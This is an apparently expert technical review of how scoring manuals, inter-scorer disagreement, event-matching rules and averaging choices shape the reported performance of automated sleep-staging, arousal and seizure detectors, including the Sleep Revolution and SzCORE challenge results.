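Wake and REM sleep have the same names in the R&K rules and the AASM manual. R&K scorers could label an epoch "movement time" when movement hid the signals. The AASM manual has no such label, so developers have to drop these epochs or guess their stage.

The conversion can't be reversed from the labels alone, because an epoch with 7 seconds of slow waves and one with 25 seconds both become N3.

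Renaming the stages also assumes that a scorer who chose S2 under the old rules would choose N2 under the new ones. In *Sleep classification according to AASM and Rechtschaffen & Kales* (2009), experienced scorers labelled the nights of 72 people under both sets of rules. Per night, they scored about 11 more minutes of N1 than of S1, about 9 more of N3 than of S3 and S4 together, and about 20 fewer of N2 than of S2. The extra N3 probably comes partly from the frontal electrodes the AASM manual added, since Kemp and colleagues found larger slow waves there.

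The converted labels in SHHS and Sleep-EDF are still R&K labels with new names. A 20-minute difference in stage totals is 40 epochs, or about 4% of a night, but more epochs may have changed stage because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Some developers merge stages further to avoid the problem. *Large-Scale Validation of a Dual Cross-Attention Network for Automated Sleep Staging* combines N1 with N2, and S1 with S2, into a single class of light sleep. It also compares the same 45 minutes of sleep scored under each set of rules, and the two hypnograms have a similar overall shape. However, the AASM version is a consensus of five scorers, while one person scored the R&K version, so some of the remaining differences may come from the scorers rather than the rules.

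The rules can affect medical findings too. *Sleep in Alzheimer's disease*, a meta-analysis, found that patients slept less and less deeply than controls under both sets of rules, but the differences were larger in studies that used AASM rules. Those studies are presumably also more recent, so the rules may not be the only cause.

Scorers seem to agree better under the newer rules. *Interrater reliability for sleep scoring* (2009), which also used 72 recordings, reported a kappa of 0.76 for the AASM rules and 0.68 for R&K. Merging S3 and S4 may explain some of the gain, since scorers then have one fewer boundary to disagree about.

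### One night, several apnoea scores

Doctors grade sleep apnoea by the apnoea-hypopnoea index (AHI), the number of apnoeas and hypopnoeas per hour of sleep. An AHI of 5 to 15 counts as mild, 15 to 30 as moderate and 30 or more as severe. An apnoea is a near-complete stop in airflow, which leaves scorers little room for interpretation, but the definition of a hypopnoea has changed repeatedly.

The AASM currently permits two definitions of hypopnoea and requires accredited centres to state in each report which one they used. Under the recommended rule, 1A, a partial drop in airflow counts as a hypopnoea if blood oxygen falls by at least 3% or if an arousal follows. Under the acceptable rule, 1B, oxygen must fall by at least 4%, whether or not an arousal follows.

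Suppose a patient sleeps for seven hours and has 14 apnoeas and 105 partial drops in airflow. Oxygen falls by 4% or more in 42 of the drops and by 3% to 4% in another 35. The remaining 28 end in an arousal with a smaller fall in oxygen. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Events that count | AHI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 14 + 42 + 35 + 28 = 119 | 17 | Moderate |
| 1B | 14 + 42 = 56 | 8 | Mild |

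In *The new AASM criteria for scoring hypopneas* (2009), Ruehland and colleagues recalculated the AHI of 328 patients under three definitions of hypopnoea. The oldest accepted any large drop in airflow, or a smaller one with a fall in oxygen or an arousal. The definition that the AASM recommended in 2007 required a 4% fall in oxygen, and it reduced the median AHI to about 30% of its value under the oldest definition. The AASM's alternative 2007 definition reduced it to about 60%. If doctors had kept the same AHI cut-offs, about 40% of the patients previously diagnosed with sleep apnoea would no longer have been diagnosed under the recommended definition.

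The AASM has since switched its recommendation from a 4% rule to a 3% rule, so a cohort description that says only "AASM recommended criteria" is ambiguous without a date. Ruehland and colleagues could apply the stricter definitions by deleting events that the original scorers had marked. Applying a looser definition to recordings scored under a strict rule requires someone to review them again, because the original scorers may not have marked the smaller events.

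In *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography*, a second technician rescored 45 nights from one American study. Agreement on the AHI was nearly perfect under both a rule that required a 4% fall in oxygen saturation and one that accepted a 3% fall or an arousal. Two scorers who agree this closely when they use the same rule can still produce very different AHIs if each uses a different one.

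### The PhysioNet 2018 labels

*You Snooze, You Win*, by Ghassemi, Moody and colleagues, describes the 2018 public competition that produced many arousal detectors. Massachusetts General Hospital supplied 1,983 overnight recordings, and the organisers released the labels for 994 of them. The "arousals" that entrants had to detect differ so much from those the AASM defines that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

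Of 44,005 target arousals in the released labels, 43,822 (99.6%) were respiratory effort-related arousals, or RERAs. A RERA is a period of laboured breathing that ends in an arousal but is too mild to count as an apnoea or hypopnoea. The organisers excluded another 114,887 arousals from scoring because they accompanied apnoeas or hypopnoeas. The AASM's arousal rule applies regardless of cause, so all of these could qualify as ordinary arousals.

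Spontaneous arousals, which have no visible cause, are a normal part of sleep, but the labels contain only 70 of them in 994 nights, so the scorers presumably left most of them unmarked. A detector that found every AASM arousal would get no credit for those after apnoeas, and each unmarked spontaneous arousal it found would count as a false alarm.

The marked periods also differ. A RERA target runs from two seconds before the scorer's mark to up to ten seconds after it, while an AASM arousal covers only the change in the EEG.

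Li and Guan (2021), in *DeepSleep convolutional neural network allows accurate and fast detection of sleep arousal*, show what a network learns from such labels. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.07 on these data. A network given all 13 channels scored 0.520, one given only the chin EMG and the sensors for chest and abdominal movement scored 0.476, and one given only the six EEG channels scored around 0.3.

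Chin tension and breathing movements thus predicted the labels far better than the EEG did, even though the AASM defines an arousal by the EEG. DeepSleep may be an excellent RERA detector, but a poor score on MESA would mostly reflect the difference between two definitions of arousal.

### Ten scorers and the same 50 nights

Scorers disagree even when they use the same manual. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Sleep Revolution, a European research project. In 2021, 50 volunteers in Iceland slept at home with recording equipment, and ten experienced scorers at seven centres (Berlin, Pavia, Brisbane, Reykjavik, Turku, Gothenburg and Lisbon) labelled every night's recording. All ten used the same software and the same version of the AASM manual.

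The project published its results in three papers. *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) compared sleep-stage scoring. *Multi-centre arousal scoring agreement in the sleep revolution* (Pitkänen, Nikkonen and colleagues, 2024) compared arousal scoring second by second, and *Temporal and sleep stage-dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* (Minna Pitkänen, Henna Pitkänen and colleagues, 2024) did the same for apnoeas and hypopnoeas. All three used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two scorers. The table adds figures from a 2022 meta-analysis of sleep staging, which *Polysomnography in Transition* cites.

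| | Sleep stage, ten scorers | Sleep stage, meta-analysis | Arousals, ten scorers | Breathing events, ten scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.25 | – |
| N1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| N2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| N3 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| REM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The meta-analysis's overall value is higher than any of its single-stage values because it comes from a different set of studies. For breathing events within a stage, scorers had to agree on both the event and the stage, which lowers those figures.

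All ten scorers chose the same sleep stage in 48% of epochs. They unanimously chose N1 in only 141 epochs across the 50 nights, about 4% of the epochs that the majority called N1. Agreement was lower in people with more breathing disturbances and more changes of stage, so cohorts of sicker patients tend to have less reliable labels.

Much of the disagreement is systematic. One scorer found an average of 20 minutes of N1 per night, and another found 60 minutes in the same recordings. For deep sleep, the lowest and highest averages were 53 and 127 minutes, and those two scorers agreed least of any pair (kappa 0.58). Nikkonen and colleagues suggest that some scorers measure each slow wave while others judge the epoch by its overall appearance.

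Scorers at the same centre seem to share scoring habits. In three of the 45 pairs, both scorers worked at the same centre, and these pairs had the three highest kappas (0.78, 0.79 and 0.85). A detector trained on one centre's labels can also learn that centre's habits.

Scorers differed even more over arousals. The number they marked in the 50 nights ranged from 2,737 to 8,679, and kappa between pairs of scorers ranged from 0.07 to 0.68. When Pitkänen and colleagues grouped overlapping marks into clusters, more than half of the clusters contained marks from only one or two scorers.

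### When nightly totals agree better than events

Clinics mostly use totals, such as the AHI or the arousal index (arousals per hour of sleep). Researchers usually measure agreement on totals by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + scorer variance + remaining variance)

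For the ten scorers, the ICC was 0.93 for the AHI but only 0.41 for the arousal index. Yet second-by-second agreement was lower for breathing events than for arousals. Scorers can evidently count similar numbers of events while disagreeing about exactly when each one starts and stops.

The ICC also depends on how much the participants vary. In these volunteers, the standard deviation was 15.6 events per hour for the AHI and 7.2 for the arousal index, so the same disagreement between scorers would lower the ICC much more for arousals. A cohort that mixes healthy people with severe apnoea patients will likewise give a higher ICC than a cohort of similar people, even with the same scorers.

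Scorers can disagree on a diagnosis even when the ICC is high. All ten scorers gave the same apnoea grade to only 34% of the volunteers. The share of volunteers graded as having no apnoea ranged from 26% to 52%, depending on the scorer.

Independent scorers might have disagreed even more about breathing. Minna Pitkänen and colleagues report that the scorers first ran the software's automatic analysis and then corrected it, as many clinics do. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* describes the same procedure for another 50 recordings from the project. When ten people correct the same automatic analysis, they will agree on any of its errors that they all overlook.

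Agreement on arousals varies widely across smaller studies. In *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography*, the first and second technicians' arousal indices had an ICC of 0.89. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies*, two scorers labelled 41 nights and reached 0.97 for the AHI but 0.62 for the arousal index. Scorers also disagreed in an older study, *Interobserver variability in recognizing arousal* (1998), where observers judged 90 events and each called between 23 and 53 of them arousals, with a kappa of 0.47.

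Training can increase agreement between scorers. For *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, four scorers from different institutions practised on a shared set of recordings until they reached 85% agreement with a lead scorer on each sleep stage. Some recordings took about four rounds. This training should make the labels more consistent, but it also spreads the lead scorer's habits to the whole dataset.

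### An arousal detector against ten people

Pitkänen and colleagues (2026) used the ten sets of arousal labels to test the MESA-trained detector from earlier sections. They had trained it on 1,642 recordings and used 205 more to choose the final version. Each MESA recording had labels from one of three scorers.

The team first trained the detector, a convolutional network, to recognise sleep stages. They then replaced its last layer with one that distinguishes arousal from no arousal, and continued training all the weights on the arousal labels. Because arousals are rare, they gave each arousal second three times the weight of any other second. In line with the AASM rule, the program discarded detections that lasted less than three seconds or began less than ten seconds after the previous one.

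In the table, a detected event counts as correct if it overlaps one the scorer marked. The majority labels again require at least five of the ten scorers to agree.

| Comparison | Event F1 | Kappa by second | ICC of arousal index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA: detector and scorer | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Iceland: detector and each scorer, median | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Iceland: scorers with each other, median | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
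| Iceland: detector and majority | 0.74 | 0.60 | – |
| Iceland: each scorer and majority, median | 0.73 | 0.59 | – |

The detector agreed with the scorers slightly better than they agreed with one another. It also agreed with the majority about as well as a typical scorer did, even though each scorer's own votes counted toward that majority. But the researchers compared the detector with all ten scorers and each scorer with the other nine, so one unusual scorer could affect the human figures a little more.

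The event F1 fell by 0.16 or by only 0.03 between MESA and Iceland, depending on the reference. An external test with a single scorer could have led to very different conclusions, because the detector's F1 against individual scorers ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. Some of this range is unavoidable. The detector marked 5,941 arousals, so even if it had found every arousal of the scorer who marked 2,737, its F1 with one-to-one matching could not have exceeded 2 × 2,737 / (2,737 + 5,941) = 0.63.

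Most of the arousal detector's errors were on debatable events. Of the clusters it missed, 57% had been marked by only one scorer and just 11% by five or more. It also detected 295 arousals that no scorer had marked. Its confidence rose steadily with the number of scorers who had marked an event, so a clinic could use that confidence to decide which detections to check.

In the Icelandic recordings, the detector's arousals had a median length of 9.0 seconds, close to the 9.1 seconds in its MESA training labels but longer than the ten scorers' median of 6.9 seconds. Pitkänen and colleagues suggest that the network may detect subtle changes at the edges of an arousal that people overlook, but they also mention the MESA labels as a possible cause. The labels seem the simpler explanation because their median is so close to the detector's. One of the ten scorers mostly marked arousals of three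 seconds, which may have made the scorers' median unusually low.

This difference lowers the second-by-second scores even when the detector finds the right event. If a 9-second detection covers a 6.9-second arousal, 2.1 seconds count as false alarms and precision for that event is 0.77.

A change in the scoring manual may also have lowered the detector's agreement with the ten scorers. MESA's scorers used the 2007 edition, but the ten scorers used a 2020 edition, published after the AASM clarified that an arousal can be scored in a wake epoch in some circumstances. The detector's kappa against the majority was 0.52 in wake epochs and between 0.59 and 0.64 in the sleep stages. However, human scorers also agree least about arousals in wake epochs, where the EEG is already active.

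The study covered many scorers but only one new recording setup. All 50 recordings came from Iceland and were made with one type of device, the Nox A1, so having ten sets of labels does not test how the detector would perform with another amplifier or montage. The 50 other Sleep Revolution recordings would have been a harder test, because they come from both Norway and Iceland and volunteers applied the electrodes themselves. But they lack the C4-M1 derivation that the detector needs, because the electrodes sit on the forehead and around the eyes.

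The participants were also volunteers, some at increased risk of a sleep disorder, and the detector has not yet been tested on a clinical population. The results support using it to study arousals in similar adults recorded with similar equipment, but not the abstract's broader conclusion that it "can reliably be used in different sleep recordings".

### What it means to agree better than people do

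A detector can outperform human agreement while still making many mistakes. Suppose that every event has a correct answer, yes or no, and that each scorer independently gets a share e of the events wrong. Two scorers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

scorer-scorer agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If the detector gets a share d wrong, also independently, its agreement with a scorer is

detector-scorer agreement = (1 − d)(1 − e) + de

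Subtracting the first expression from the second gives (e − d)(1 − 2e). If scorers are right more than half the time and d is smaller than e, the detector agrees with scorers more often than they agree with each other. For example, if scorers get 20% of difficult events wrong and the detector gets 15% wrong, two scorers agree on 68% of these events and the detector agrees with a scorer on 71%. Agreement between two scorers is lower because it is affected by both people's errors, while agreement between the detector and a scorer is affected by one person's errors and the detector's less frequent ones.

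Beating human agreement therefore suggests that a detector departs from the consensus less often than a typical scorer does, which is useful, especially for research that needs consistent labels for thousands of nights. How impressive this is depends on the task. For arousals, the detector only had to beat a median kappa of 0.46.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If all the scorers overlook the same faint arousals, or leave the same mistake in an automatic draft, a detector that makes the same errors will agree with them more. Agreement between scorers cannot reveal an error they all make. One could check whether a detector's arousal index predicts an outcome that matters to patients, such as daytime sleepiness, better than a scorer's does. Pitkänen and colleagues leave validation against clinical outcomes to future work.

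Sleep staging has reached a similar point. Dei Rossi and colleagues tested a combination of staging models on the two Dreem cohorts, which had supplied no training data. It beat the best individual scorer by about four points of macro F1 on each cohort. In *Automated sleep staging algorithms*, de Chazal, Mazzotti and Cistulli (2022) had already asked whether manual scoring now limits how well such models can appear to perform. It clearly does when the reference is one person's labels, because a model that perfectly reproduced the consensus of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers would agree with an average individual scorer on only 86% of epochs.

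Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman's networks averaged an external kappa of 0.54, well below the 0.71 that the ten scorers reached. The comparison is rough because the recordings and people differ, but ordinary disagreement between scorers probably does not explain the whole gap.

### Majority labels, soft labels and several scorers

When several people score each recording, the usual approach is to take a majority vote. This removes one person's oddities, so a vote of five or ten people is a steadier reference for a test than any one of them. But it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one, and it needs a rule for breaking ties. Nikkonen and colleagues used a fixed order of stages for the 3.6% of epochs that were tied.

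Voting also shrinks the classes that scorers disagree about most. The ten scorers found an average of 1,892 minutes of N1 in the 50 nights, but the majority labels contain only 1,648 minutes, 13% less. Even when several scorers chose N1, the vote often went to N2 or wake. Requiring more votes similarly reduces the number of arousals. The detector's event F1 was highest against events that four scorers had marked, mainly because their number was closest to the number it had detected.

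Soft labels keep the votes. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, mixed them into a common training technique called label smoothing. A network normally learns from a target that gives the correct stage a probability of 1 and the others 0. Ordinary smoothing takes a share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over the five stages, which discourages overconfidence. Fiorillo and colleagues spread it according to the scorers' votes instead:

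target = (1 − α) × majority label + α × share of votes for each stage

Suppose three scorers choose N2, two choose N1, and α is 0.5.

| Target | N1 | N2 | Each other stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Smoothing with the votes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ordinary smoothing gives REM sleep the same probability as N1, although no scorer voted for REM sleep. Smoothing based on the votes trains the network to reflect which stages scorers could reasonably confuse.

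The team tested soft labels with two small networks on the Dreem cohorts and on 70 recordings of women with disordered breathing in sleep, which six scorers had labelled. Performance improved on all three datasets. The networks' probabilities across the night also matched the scorers' votes more closely, by up to 6.4% on a measure of similarity. These gains are modest, and because the networks were tested against the same groups of scorers they had learned from, the experiment does not show whether soft labels help with a new scoring centre.

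Another option is to have several scorers label different recordings, once each. This can teach a network about disagreement too. If a share q of scorers would call a certain kind of epoch N1 and the rest would call it N2, the usual training loss, averaged over many such epochs, is

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

where p is the network's probability for N1. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so the network's probability should approach the share of votes even though no epoch has more than one label.

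Two results fit this explanation. The arousal detector was trained on single labels, yet its confidence tracked how many scorers agreed in Iceland. Dei Rossi and colleagues found that disagreement among their staging models predicted where the Dreem scorers would disagree, with an AUC of up to 0.828. The models' training cohorts mostly have one set of labels per night.

The ten Sleep Revolution scorers produced 500 scored nights from 50 people. Scoring 500 different people once each would probably be better for training, since it gives the network more variety in both patients and signals. Repeated scoring is worth the effort for testing, because without it nobody can tell a detector's error from a scorer's. The scorers of the training data should also come from different centres. MESA's three scorers all worked for one reading centre under one manual, and the detector trained on their scoring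 learned to mark arousals about two seconds longer than the ten scorers did.

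## How events are matched and scores averaged

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a detector's score depends on when a detection counts as finding an event and how results from multiple patients are combined into one number. Studies make these choices differently, and the choices can change F1 by 0.3 even when the detections are the same.

### When a detection counts as a match

Suppose a scorer marks an arousal from 100 to 106 seconds and a detector marks one from 110 to 116 seconds.

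| Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Any overlap | One miss and one false alarm |
| Any overlap, after extending the scorer's arousal to 98–116 seconds | One correct detection |
| Both fall in the same 30-second epoch (90–120 seconds) | One correct epoch |
| Second by second | Six missed seconds and six false ones |

The second rule comes from a published evaluation by Ehrlich and colleagues, as described by Pitkänen and colleagues. It extends each manual arousal by 2 seconds before its start and 10 seconds after its end, much like the PhysioNet 2018 labels. It also merges detections up to 3 seconds apart and discards any shorter than 15 seconds. This rule would therefore discard the six-second detection above, but it would count a detection from 107 to 122 seconds as correct, whereas plain overlap would count it as an error.

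Ehrlich's detector was trained on MESA and reached an event F1 of 0.81 on other MESA recordings. Pitkänen and colleagues, who matched events by plain overlap, got 0.77 with theirs. We can't tell from these two figures which detector is better.

Rules for cleaning up detections also affect the scores. Suppose a detector marks arousals at 200–206 and 214–220 seconds, and the scorer marked only the second. Pitkänen and colleagues delete an arousal that starts less than 10 seconds after the previous one ends. Their rule would keep only the first detection, giving one false alarm and one miss. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues merge arousals separated by up to 10 seconds. Their rule would produce a single detection from 200 to 220 seconds, which counts as correct.

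Scoring by the second usually gives lower scores than scoring by the event. Mohammadi and Zarei report both types of score for the same seizure detections on the Temple corpus.

| Detector | Event F1 | Second-by-second F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EventNet | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| EEGNet | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The detectors rank in the same order either way, so here the choice would mislead only a reader who compared figures across the two columns.

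### Pooling patients or averaging them

F1 can be calculated directly from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and misses (false negatives, FN):

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

A researcher with data from several patients can add up the counts across patients and calculate one F1, or calculate an F1 for each patient and take the mean. In an invented example, patient A has 100 events and patient B has two.

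| | TP | FP | FN | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Patient B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Pooled counts | 91 | 19 | 11 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean over patients | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The pooled score of 0.86 comes almost entirely from patient A. It is a better guide than the mean of 0.53 across patients to how the detector will do on the next hundred events from a similar mix of patients. Doctors usually want to know how the detector will do on the next patient, which the mean predicts better. But the mean is noisier, because a patient with a single seizure has a sensitivity of either 0 or 1.

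A third option is to average sensitivity and precision over patients and then calculate F1 from the two averages. Here that gives 2 × 0.70 × 0.50 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 0.58.

A further patient, C, had two events, but the detector flagged nothing. C's sensitivity is 0, but C's precision is 0 / 0, which is undefined. The third method gives 0.48 if the researcher leaves C out of the average precision and 0.39 if the researcher counts C's precision as zero. Adding C lowers the pooled F1 only from 0.86 to 0.85.

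### The SzCORE rules

Seizure researchers have gone furthest in agreeing on such choices. *SzCORE* (Seizure Community Open-source Research Evaluation; Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common set of rules for testing seizure detectors.

The rules require EDF recordings from 19 scalp electrodes in a fixed order, sampled 256 times a second, with each electrode measured against the average of all 19. Labels and detections share one format, a plain text file with a row for each seizure. Any detector that accepts these formats can run on any dataset that uses them.

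Some public datasets don't meet SzCORE's requirements. CHB-MIT, a collection of recordings from children with epilepsy, contains only voltage differences between pairs of electrodes. Mohammadi and Zarei show that these pairs form three unconnected groups of electrodes, so nobody can compute the voltages SzCORE requires. Some Temple recordings lack electrodes, and SzCORE fills the gaps with zeros, the same practice that lowered BrainOmni's scores.

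For matching, SzCORE has these rules:

- Two events less than 90 seconds apart become one.
- An event longer than five minutes becomes several events of at most five minutes each.
- A detection is correct if it overlaps a seizure at all, counting the 30 seconds before the seizure and the 60 seconds after it as part of the seizure.

The first two rules apply to both labels and detections. The 90-second threshold is the sum of the two tolerances. If two seizures were closer together than this, their widened windows would overlap and one detection could match both. The limit is five minutes because very few seizures last longer, and doctors treat those that do as a separate emergency called status epilepticus.

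The tolerances allow for the vague start and end of most seizures. They are generous, as an example from the scoring software's documentation shows. PyPI's *Library for measuring performance of time series classification* has a 66-minute recording with seizures at 8–12, 30–35 and 48–50 minutes. The detections are at 8–12, 28–32, 50.5–51 and 60–62 minutes. Working through the rules by hand gives these scores:

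| Scoring | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second by second | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| By event, no tolerance | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| By event, SzCORE tolerances | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The difference comes from the third detection, which starts 30 seconds after the last seizure has ended. SzCORE still counts that seizure as found. This is reasonable if a doctor will review the recording later, since the detection leads them to the right part of it, but it would be a poor way to judge a bedside alarm. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore measured delays separately. On unaltered recordings, three of their four detectors typically responded 8 to 26 seconds after a seizure began, while EventNet's detections mostly started before the marked onset.

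Merging and splitting can also change the number of seizures. The test portion of the Temple corpus has 469 annotated seizures, but Mohammadi and Zarei had 340 events after both steps. The Siena dataset had 47 seizures before and after.

Dan and colleagues call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to change them. They ask researchers to also report second-by-second scores and false alarms per day. Unlike precision, the false alarm rate doesn't automatically get worse when seizures are rarer. They leave out specificity and accuracy because both are close to 100% when seizures are rare.

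SzCORE averages scores over patients, but EPFL's evaluation program has a setting that turns this off. Mohammadi and Zarei follow SzCORE's matching rules but pool the counts instead of averaging over patients, so their scores are not comparable with those from the SzCORE challenge.

### The SzCORE challenge

The challenge was held alongside a conference on AI in epilepsy in March 2025. Teams submitted finished detectors as sealed software packages, and the organisers ran them on recordings that no entrant had seen. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

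The recordings came from the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Dianalund, Denmark. They cover 65 patients aged 5 to 66, including eight children, and total 4,360 hours, with 18 to 98 hours per patient. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion, which left 398 seizures. Every patient had at least one seizure, so sensitivity could be calculated for all of them, but the challenge did not measure false alarms in patients without seizures.

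Teams could train on any public or private data. They submitted 30 entries, of which 28 ran successfully. Several entries were versions of the same method, so there were 20 different approaches, most of them based on deep learning.

SeizureTransformer won with an F1 of 32%. It had a sensitivity of 37%, a precision of 29% and 1.34 false alarms a day. The other entries in the top five detected up to 58% of seizures but raised up to 14 false alarms a day.

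These averages include 15 of the 65 patients on whom all of the top five entries scored zero, which means that none of them found a single seizure. SeizureTransformer's average sensitivity on the other 50 patients must then have been about 0.37 × 65 / 50 = 48%.

An earlier version of the paper gives the winner's F1 as 43%, not 32%. Its sensitivity is the same in both versions, but its precision is 45% in the earlier version and 29% in the published one. The most likely reason is the problem of patient C. The published version counts precision as zero for a patient in whom a detector flags nothing, while the earlier version probably left such patients out of the average. If so, SeizureTransformer flagged something in about 42 of the 65 patients (65 × 29 / 45) and nothing in the other 23. Other entries also fit this explanation.

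| Entry | False alarms per day | F1, earlier version | F1, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 1 | 43% | 32% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 14 | 31% | 30% |
| zhu-transformer | 24 | 20% | 19% |
| SeizUnet | 4 | 19% | 11% |
| EventNet | 20 | 14% | 14% |
| Channel-adaptive | 1 | 14% | 7% |

Scores fell a lot for entries that raised few alarms but barely fell for those that raised many. SeizureTransformer's lead over DeepSOZ-HEM shrank from 12 points to 2, although neither detector had changed.

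The organisers also ranked the entries on each patient separately and averaged the ranks. HySEIZa v1 had the best average rank, and SeizureTransformer came ninth. The differences between HySEIZa v1 and seven other entries, including SeizureTransformer, were not statistically significant.

However, average rank can favour a detector that raises many false alarms. A detector that finds one seizure but raises a hundred false alarms has an F1 of about 2% for that patient, which is higher than the zero for a detector that flagged nothing. SeizFormer ranked just above SeizureTransformer, although few hospitals would prefer a detector that raised 83 false alarms a day and had an F1 of 4% in the earlier version.

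The choice of threshold also affects the scores. One team entered the detector S4Seizure three times, changing only the threshold. In the earlier version, its F1 ranged from 24% to 34%, its sensitivity from 30% to 56%, and its false alarms from 2 to 13 a day. The competition therefore tested both how well the teams' networks recognise seizures and how well the teams had guessed a suitable threshold for unfamiliar patients. This seems fair, since a hospital without labelled recordings would also have to guess.

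Under the five-minute rule, a program that marked an entire recording as seizure would have its output split into 24 × 12 = 288 events a day. It would miss no seizures, but nearly all of those events would be false alarms. An entry called STORM, at the bottom of the table, scored about the same, with a sensitivity of 99% and 290 false alarms a day. It may not have marked the entire recording, because marks less than 90 seconds apart are merged.

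### How much of the gap is due to the data?

Most teams had reported much higher scores for their own detectors than those detectors achieved in the challenge. Channel-adaptive's developers reported an F1 of 78%, but it scored 7% in the challenge. The figures for DeepSOZ-HEM were 68% and 30%. Dan and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors generalise poorly.

The comparison does not separate two possible causes of the difference in scores. The teams had tested on other recordings, often a held-back part of their training data, and some may also have counted events differently. The paper lists their figures without the scoring rule used for each.

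The proportion of seizure segments in the test set could by itself produce a large gap between F1 scores. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an F1 of 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of seizure and seizure-free segments, but only about 0.02 on recordings where seizures are as rare as in the Temple archive.

The paper's appendix helps to separate the two causes, because the organisers also ran the open-source entries on other datasets under the SzCORE rules. They planned to use four datasets, but none of the entries could run on CHB-MIT. That left Siena, the Temple corpus and SeizeIT1, a set of long hospital recordings from the Belgian university KU Leuven. The table leaves out the Temple corpus because most entries had trained on it.

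| Entry | Team's own figure | Siena | SeizeIT1 | Filadelfia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet | 22–52% | 53% | 22% | 14% |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51% | 48% | 11% | 19% |
| EEGWaveNet | 2–31% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| SeizureTransformer | None | Used in training | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 68% | Used in training | 24% | 30% |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | Used in training | 2% | 7% |
| SD2025 | 43% | Used in training | 1% | 2% |

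For EventNet and zhu-transformer, the organisers' results on Siena and SeizeIT1 span almost exactly the range the developers had reported. The developers evidently counted events much as the organisers did, and the detectors' lower scores on Filadelfia come from the recordings. Zhu-transformer's challenge score is within its reported range, so the two results don't conflict.

These two detectors were trained only on the Temple corpus, so Siena and Filadelfia were equally new to them. Their good results on Siena therefore did not come from training on it, and EventNet's fall from 53% on Siena to 14% on Filadelfia is a difference between two external tests.

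Much of that fall probably comes from how rare seizures are. Siena has about 8 seizures per day of recording, because its creators selected recordings that contained them, and Filadelfia has 2.2. In Mohammadi and Zarei's test on Siena, EventNet had a sensitivity of 0.55 and 7.0 false alarms a day, for a pooled F1 of 0.46. (The organisers' 53% for the same dataset is probably higher because they averaged over patients.)

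| EventNet | Seizures per day | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siena | 8.0 | 0.55 | 7.0 | 0.46 |
| Siena, if seizures were as rare as at Filadelfia | 2.2 | 0.55 | 7.0 | 0.23 |
| Filadelfia, calculated from its averages | 2.2 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.11 |

The calculation is rough, because the last row treats averages over patients as pooled figures. Still, it suggests that rarer seizures would halve EventNet's score even if it worked just as well in Denmark, and that extra false alarms roughly halve it again. Only the drop from extra false alarms is a failure to generalise in any useful sense. EventNet's sensitivity was, if anything, slightly higher in Denmark.

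The two causes can't be separated for DeepSOZ-HEM, Channel-adaptive and SD2025. They were trained on both Siena and the Temple corpus, so the appendix has no external score for them on an easier dataset. Their results on SeizeIT1 show that Filadelfia was not unusually hard for them. Finding out how much of the 78% or 68% came from counting would require scoring their developers' original test recordings by the SzCORE rules.

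The main test set also came from one hospital, which recorded with one model of amplifier. Dan and colleagues suggest that the children and the portable equipment made these recordings difficult, but data from one centre are not enough to tell which of its features mattered.

SeizeIT1 offers a partial check. The nine open-source entries scored on both datasets had an average F1 of 15% on SeizeIT1 and 14% at Filadelfia, so low scores are not peculiar to the Danish centre. The organisers also report a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two datasets, compared with 0.73 for Siena and 0.54 for the Temple corpus. They say they left out detectors trained on the dataset in question. But these correlations cover 13 or 14 entries, while the appendix lists only ten, of which just two were not trained on the Temple corpus. The correlations must therefore include results missing from the appendix.

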